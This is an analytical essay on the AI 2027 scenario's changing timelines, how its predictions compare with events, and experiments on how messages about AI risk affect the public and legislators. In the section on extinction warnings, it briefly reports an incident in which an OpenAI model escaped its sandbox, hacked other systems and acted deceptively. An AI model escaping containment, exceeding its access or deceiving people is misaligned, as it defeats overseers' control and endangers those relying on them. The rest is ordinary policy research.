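*AI 2027* gave readers mixed signals about how likely its story was. The introduction on its website calls the story a "best guess". In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would probably go more slowly. He also disclosed that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying". The scenario itself also mentioned the team's uncertainty, and a footnote to "best guess" explained that their medians were somewhat later than the story's dates, but readers can miss a footnote much more easily than a year in the title.

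A missed date could also discredit the warning. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary, even if superintelligence is only a few years away. Survey experiments that give respondents short or long timelines can measure the immediate effect on concern, but not how trust changes after a date has passed.

### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project has published the changes in its forecasts in unusual detail. The table gives the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

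| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months sooner | About 18 months sooner |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner |
| November 2026 | Group estimate: 35–65% chance before 2028 | Group estimate: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

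These figures, up to January 2026, come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which also lists older ones. In 2018, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070, and in 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. The changes since *AI 2027* was published are much smaller, but far more people followed them.

The dates moved later in 2025. Lifland changed his in July, partly because of corrections to the original model. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

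The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, brought forward its dates for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Ten doublings would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, so this change alone can move a forecast by more than a year. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months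 at the new rate.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, barely changed the dates but relied less on time horizons. The authors now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They also specified that their forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of them had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so the earlier and later dates are not strictly comparable.

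The latest revision, on 10 November 2026, is also the most dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, so his forecast moved at least a year earlier in under three months.

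The main reason was a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They had put the chance of this below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

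The forecast changed so much because of one report that it may well change again. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. Its main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Others who took METR's report seriously drew more cautious conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work, which is the usual reason people expect slow progress. Tadepalli also thought more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to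 Anthropic's speed-up. This second objection bears more directly on the group's main forecast because, if it is correct, AI doing research accounts for only part of the acceleration.

### The dispute over the longer timelines

Critics challenged the authors' credibility most in the months when their dates were moving later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo publicly agreed that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and said his estimate was now around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, complained that a project called AI 2027 should change its name if its authors now expected 2030, or at least make a correction bigger than a footnote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticized predictions that human-level AI is near, dismissed the scenario as science fiction.

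The authors kept the title. On 22 November they added a note to the introduction saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

A wave of press stories still followed in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project replied by listing the mistakes of four newspapers and magazines, which it named. Some had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Several had credited Kokotajlo with a forecast that used Lifland's assumptions, which the project's website displayed by default.

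The group's other complaint was about the difference between the most likely year, or mode, and the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. If the median then moves to 2031, the forecast has slipped by two years, but a journalist who compares the new median with the old mode will report a slip of four.

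The record supports the authors on this point. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, while anyone counting from the year in the title would get more than three. But Krishnan's complaint about the name still holds after their reply. The authors chose a title that contained only the mode, and they conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. They took more than seven months to put the explanation in the introduction rather than just in a footnote, and by then most of the early readers had gone.

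Kokotajlo still had access to politicians after the episode. He reported on the AI Futures Project blog that he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. It is much harder to tell how the episode affected ordinary readers' trust, since nobody appears to have tracked them.

### How the predictions compare with events

Marcus's charge that the scenario was fiction is easier to assess, because many of its predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) scored the 2025 predictions by pace, where 100% means events are moving exactly as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, until October, which is roughly a third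 of the predicted pace.

The authors estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they corrected its dates to match. In the scenario, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it begins after 32 months, in late 2027, and ends in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

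The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions were also accurate, such as its account of AI agents that could book a trip but struggled to find many users. However, it gave the fictional company OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while its authors estimated the real gap between the top American companies at two months at most.

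The authors scored their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts drew attention to a score of 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research, the process that drives the scenario's plot. One of the authors replied that the score was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. That makes the scenario's rate of change look more accurate, but it also means that the scenario overestimated the speed-up at its starting point.

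By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. They reported that China had not combined its AI companies into a national project, although the scenario had described this happening in mid-2026. Their largest error was about public attention rather than technology. They had predicted that a survey would show the public ranking AI much higher among its concerns, but the survey showed no such rise. They still thought AI had become much more salient over the past year, and wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure.

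The measures still conflict at the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as showing that AI is speeding up research earlier than in the scenario. Time horizons, however, are well behind it. A typical path at the scenario's speed has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about one work week. If its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it is between seven and ten hours. The scenario has therefore predicted the direction of events better than their timing, and its most important predictions, for 2027, are still untested.

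### Scenarios with several paths

A writer can avoid some of these problems by describing several futures. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same timetable until late 2027 and differ in what people decide to do. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, described five futures that also differ in how fast AI improves. They include a rapid takeoff, a plateau, an arms race, domination by a few large companies, and international diplomacy.

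One slow year can't discredit a set of scenarios that runs from plateau to takeoff, and readers are less likely to mistake one path for a prediction. Officials can also test a policy against each scenario to find out where it fails. But such a set is very hard to prove wrong, and it is harder to retell than a single story. Unless it includes probabilities, a minister can't tell from it which future to prepare for first, and readers can pick the one they find most comfortable.

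The AI Futures Project tried a different solution in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which it presented as a recommendation that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Because that date is a recommendation, it can't be called a failed forecast. But the story also assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and four months later the same group estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028.

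Mowshowitz suggests that people who have to make plans prepare for both possibilities. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

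## Survey experiments on members of the public

Writers who put dates on their scenarios hope that people will take AI more seriously if it seems close. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, tested this idea on 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts' predictions that AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while the control group got no forecast. Everyone then rated how worried they were about losing their job, estimated when automation would affect it, and gave their views on several policies.

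Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's journal article, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). UC Merced's press release about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent on this point. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later, in line with the abstract, that only the 2060 group became significantly more worried. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, concern was higher than in the control group, by an amount the press release calls modest. Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining stayed about the same.

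Hearing a forecast therefore made people a little more worried, but bringing the date closer had no clear further effect. The study could still have missed a small one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five percentage points between two groups of that size. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible, but the result doesn't establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one. With groups this small, if worry had risen by six points in the 2060 group and five in the others, only the six-point rise would have been statistically significant.

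### Arguments about extinction

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments for this danger, and then estimated the chance again.

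In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average estimate of 24%. The rise may be due to chance. About 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and if each had been equally likely to do either, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time.

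One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. Campaigners who pick messages by asking people which is most convincing may therefore pick one that changes few minds.

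In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in a later poll, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Forty people are too few to settle whether counterarguments lower estimates, but the first poll is closer to what the public usually hears, which includes the other side. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event also heard a two-sided conversation, but its estimates rose. Afterwards, 96% agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

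The argument that experts are worried was the least effective. It gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts consider possible. A reader commenting on the post suggested that people with higher estimates had moved towards that number, which is plausible, since the median estimate was 11%. If so, a warning that alarms researchers can reassure people who had feared worse. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as the pace of change or the spread of dangerous tools. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change if the poll were repeated.

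### Political messages about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political messages about AI. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, and registered their plan, including their hypotheses, in advance. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement.

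The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Response | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
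|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% in the control group) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% in the control group) | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

In Battiston and colleagues' study, a three-paragraph warning raised demand for government action by more than the two-year, six-year or 36-year forecasts did in Menon and Zhang's study, where policy views hardly changed. But the studies asked different questions. Battiston and colleagues first asked whether politicians should intervene at all, and saying yes to that commits a person to very little. When they asked about particular policies, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Since even the optimistic statement had this effect, thinking about the subject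 may have mattered more than the warning. Support for a tax on robots did differ between people who read the pessimistic statement and those who read the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. Their figures support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what most campaigners say. The pessimistic statement made more people want the government to act but barely changed their willingness to sign a petition. Stated willingness also did not predict behaviour well, as almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org and only about 3% did.

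The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected an effect that had kept its full size but could easily have missed one that had shrunk by half. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about.

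Campaigners' opponents can use the same methods to promote optimism about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. Voters who see both warnings about AI and advertisements for it may end up keeping their original opinions.

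Some researchers have let people see what AI can do instead of describing it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment that gave some of its 1,041 working-age British participants direct experience of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The experience didn't make them feel more at risk, and they came to like the technology more. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Support for a policy can therefore rise without more worry, although campaigners usually expect concern to come first.

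Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Workers can learn something about their own future from such a video that a general forecast leaves out. The statements that Battiston and colleagues tested themselves were about the whole economy, and they did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs.

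### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public of extinction or of harms that people already recognise, such as job losses, biased decisions and damage to children. Critics of extinction warnings object that they distract people from harms AI is causing now, and that they fail to move people to action.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first objection in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs on a single topic, which was either AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the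 style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise of 0.31 was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. At the usual threshold, about three of those would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

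In February, ratings of present harms rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which was also not significant, but the estimate was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

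Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or unemployment, at least in the short run. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as an example of a general pattern in which one worry about AI adds to another. Institutions may work differently, because a parliamentary committee with time for four hearings has to drop a subject to add one, while a person can raise two ratings at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The experiments can't settle that argument, because they didn't measure how governments divide their time or money.

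The main evidence for the second objection, that extinction warnings don't mobilise people, is a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each participant made 15 such choices from sets of four, so they saw each message about three times on average.

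Jobs ranked first of the six themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Respondents had to choose between messages, so they could not call every one important.

Trippenbach and colleagues call their test experimental validation, but it measures preference and doesn't show that any of the messages causes people to act. There was no control group, and participants compared messages instead of receiving one and then deciding whether to do something. The scores rank the six themes against each other, so a high or low score doesn't show whether a theme is effective. The AI Impacts polls also give a reason to distrust judgments of what is compelling, since people gave high marks to an argument about music.

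Their results also depend on particular wordings. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average score for the mental health theme. Without it, the theme's score was about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so a better sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's rank too. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first without prompting anyone to contact a representative.

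More recent research for campaigners suggests that extinction warnings may have lacked a believable example. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of dial tests, in which focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

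In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

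Engagious credits the incident, but it did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it made other changes between rounds. In the second script, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or the people in the room, might explain the difference between the rounds. That difference is still consistent with the poor results for expert opinion in the AI Impacts polls.

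Appeals to experts can work for other purposes. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about agreement among scientists increased their support for beneficial AI. Climate campaigners also use this method. People may be more willing to believe experts when the news is welcome.

Engagious recommends using both kinds of message, starting with harms people already know, then moving to the incident, catastrophe, and finally specific regulations. This makes the choice between extinction and everyday harms less stark than Trippenbach and colleagues present it. Engagious also found in its first round that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people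 that extinction is a risk. A campaign to ban superintelligence has a harder task, because a ban makes little sense to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Offering a remedy may matter as much as which danger a campaign describes. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which summarises a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, describes a study of 1,200 Americans who received messages about existential risk with different emotional appeals. Fear and the credibility of the message were the key factors in how large people thought the risk was. Persuading people that regulation could work seemed even more important than fear in building support for it. Researchers can randomly assign a message but not the feeling it produces, so the link between fear and opinion is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of messages. The finding about regulation may still help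 to explain why Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern without changing views of retraining or a basic income, since the forecasts gave no reason to think such policies would help.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, pools experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI, which combined a danger, a remedy and someone to blame, increased support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics. In the paper's example, a speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, accuses large companies of planning to keep the profits, and promises a guaranteed new job, healthcare and protection from losing one's home.

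Those videos use a date as close as the ones in Menon and Zhang's study, but the experiments can't isolate the date's effect. The experiments also measured support for a party, which the promise of free healthcare might raise without making viewers more worried about AI. A message that helps one party could even do harm if campaigners want both parties to act.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to a fair comparison of messages about extinction and messages about present harms, because people were randomly assigned to headlines about one or the other. The researchers also asked about support for a petition on responsible AI development, but their article covers only whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Extinction warnings raise concern about extinction, but people reliably say they care more about jobs and children. It is still unclear whether a campaign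 about jobs would get more people to act than an equally good one about extinction.

### From a single text to a long campaign

No published experiment appears to have shown a random group of people METR's time-horizon chart, or any other real chart of AI progress, and compared their views with a control group's. Nor does any appear to have tested the effect of seeing updated versions over months. This is a large gap, because a recurring indicator is supposed to persuade through regular updates. The experiments on forecasts and arguments can't show whether a chart would be more or less convincing than a forecast. It could be more convincing because it shows what has already happened, whereas people have to trust an expert's view of the future to believe a forecast, or less convincing because readers have to understand an unfamiliar measure such as the time horizon.

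Survey experiments probably overstate how much attention a campaign gets. Battiston and colleagues required participants to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. If only one voter in ten read a campaign's message that carefully and the others ignored it, the rise of 6.7 percentage points in demand for intervention would shrink to less than 0.7 points across the electorate.

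Repeated messages could, however, add up to a larger effect. If each message adds 6.7 points and half of the effect disappears every month, the total effect on a person who gets one message a month is 6.7 points after the first, about 10 after the second and nearly 12 after the third, and it approaches 13.4 points. Under the same assumptions, the effect of a single message falls to 1.7 points after two months, which Battiston and colleagues' follow-up would almost certainly have missed. Their finding that the effect had gone is therefore compatible with a slow build-up, but equally with a complete loss between messages, in which case a campaigner who writes every two months starts from zero each time. The calculation also assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, although people may get bored or stop believing warnings that haven't come true.

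Almost all of these experiments measure concern or belief, and hardly any measure salience. Survey questions about AI make even the control group think about the subject, so the experiments miss some of the effect a campaign might have by bringing AI to people's attention. A better test would show people a message and ask them weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention AI, which issues matter most to them.

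In the follow-up by Battiston and colleagues, about 40% of participants said they had read at least one article on automation or AI, and 25% said they had looked for a political leader's position on it. These figures are for the whole follow-up sample. Without a comparison between the groups, we can't tell whether the statements made anyone more interested.

Most of the fieldwork is also old by the standards of AI. Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues all ran their main experiments in 2024, when AI models had much shorter time horizons than they do now. A text predicting job losses in 2026 may have sounded absurd to someone who had tried a chatbot in early 2024, but the same person might believe a similar forecast now. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident suggests that real events can make warnings more credible. However, people who already worry about AI have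 less room to worry more, and someone who has seen dozens of news stories about it may learn nothing from one more text. The effects measured in 2024 could therefore understate or overstate what a campaign would achieve today.

Newer experiments may help. In *Anticipating AI*, Fossett (2026) registered one on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, due to run from July 2025 to September 2026. The researchers are keeping the design secret until the study ends so that participants don't find out about it. In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) planned to compare six short lessons about different aspects of AI with a control group.

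*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) describes a study of 1,500 people scheduled for June 2026. Participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making them more productive, or one on an unrelated topic in economics. Half also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions. The earlier experiments mix the effect of learning something with the effect of being reminded of AI, and this design could help separate the two.

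The best of the planned tests of whether effects last is in Japan. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026) uses a national survey that questions many of the same people in each round. In late 2026, about half of some 9,000 participants see a published estimate of how many Japanese workers have jobs highly exposed to AI. All participants answer questions about redistribution and AI regulation, and the researchers plan to ask them again in early 2027 without repeating the estimate. They expect about 6,300 people to return, more than twice as many as in Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, which gives them a better chance of detecting an effect that has faded but not disappeared.

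## Experiments and surveys with legislators and officials

Campaigners can also write to legislators directly. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, of Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to test which kinds of message get a response. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*).

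### Emails about AI policy

Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails either told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics. The stories covered subjects such as the rivalry between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

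An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher among offices that got a story and 28% higher among those that got expert information. Legislators of both parties engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition.

Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate, which the abstract doesn't give. A 34% increase would mean 17 more offices in every thousand if 5% of control offices engaged, and 68 more if 20% did. The true rate may well have been low. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report that when they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI that December, only about 2% of offices took part, although a survey takes more effort than a click.

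The gap between 34% and 28% is probably too small to matter. If the groups were equal in size, each type of email went to about 2,430 offices. With a control rate of 5%, stories would have engaged only about seven more offices than expert information did, a difference chance could easily produce.

The 2024 article calls stories "just as persuasive as expert information", but the experiment didn't measure persuasion. A legislator who thinks AI regulation is foolish may click on a fact sheet to see the other side's case, and the person who clicks may be an assistant. The control email also gave recipients less reason to click, since an organisation's website is less inviting than a story about a wrongful arrest. Clicking is an early form of policymaker attention and takes very little effort. The experiment therefore suggests that a campaign will get more responses if it sends a chart or a story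 than if it only introduces itself, but not that anyone who looks at the chart will change position.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which is encouraging for campaigners who want to reach newcomers. But offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more. Some legislatures have full-time staff, while others meet for only a month a year. As Schiff and Schiff point out, the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most, and email is a poor way to reach them.

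According to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, policymakers may engage less when the sender tells someone else's story, possibly because it seems inauthentic. Most groups that campaign on AI progress would have to tell other people's stories, as the think tank did with Williams's.

Email has probably become a harder way to get attention since 2021. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote emails to state legislators. Legislators replied to these at nearly the same rate as to emails written by people when the subject was gun control or health policy, but less often when it was policing, reproductive rights or taxes. Anyone can now produce thousands of plausible letters at almost no cost, so a genuine email about AI has more competition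 than it did in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

### Briefings on real bills

Other researchers have measured whether information changes what legislators publicly support. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer used field experiments to study how legislators learn from staff briefings, colleagues and group discussion. He got access to a southern state legislature by offering to work as an unpaid intern for its caucus on veterans' affairs.

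In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Zelizer describes the first experiment, from 2015. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. Each briefing was a one-page research report and a short discussion. He then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, meaning publicly added their name in support.

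In one experiment, legislators were about five percentage points, or 60%, more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it, which implies that support rose from roughly 8% to 13%. The difference can be attributed to the briefings because the bills each legislator heard about were chosen at random.

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and also looked for effects on colleagues. Legislators in this state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in one room and talked all day. When Zelizer briefed one legislator, the office mate also became more likely to cosponsor the bill. This effect was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator who was briefed.

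This spillover supports the campaigners' hope that informed legislators will influence others. It doesn't show whether common knowledge played a part, because an assistant could simply have passed on the facts. The podcast's other guest, Christian Fong of the University of Michigan, found a similar pattern in the US Congress. When a member joins a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with them on the committee's subjects about four more times per session. Campaigners with little time may therefore do better to brief the few legislators whom others consult on technology than to send the same report to everyone.

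Zelizer's bills were also easier to support than most AI legislation. Veterans are popular, and the parties rarely disagree about them. One bill would have stopped students in military training from losing part of their scholarships because of the extra classes they had to take. It still failed, because it would have cost the state perhaps half a million dollars. A bill that restricts AI companies would face organised opponents as well as questions about cost, and Zelizer expects less spillover on contested issues.

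Legislators also learned from the briefings what a particular bill would do, which a chart of AI progress doesn't show. Two legislators who both accept that time horizons are doubling every few months may still draw opposite conclusions, with one wanting to regulate AI companies and the other wanting to attract them to the state. A campaign that wants cosponsors has to explain why AI progress is a reason to support its bill.

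### Who provides the information

The same kind of briefing can fail when it comes from someone else. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments from 2016 to 2018 with people who lobby legislators. The first involved 81 of the 99 members of the southern legislature's lower house. The researchers randomly assigned each member to meet a staffer from the veterans' caucus, a citizen advocate or neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, knew many of its members and had interviewed some of them on his own television show. He and the staffer gave legislators the same information in person.

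The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, while the advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. The unadjusted increase for the staffer was more than ten points, but by chance he had briefed legislators on two bills that were popular anyway, and Camp and colleagues adjusted for this.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only two people, one assigned 29 legislators and the other 24, and the staffer may have been better at explaining bills. If the conclusion is right, it matters a good deal for groups such as ControlAI, whose staff brief legislators as advocates for a policy. Legislators might give the same chart more weight if their own research service presented it.

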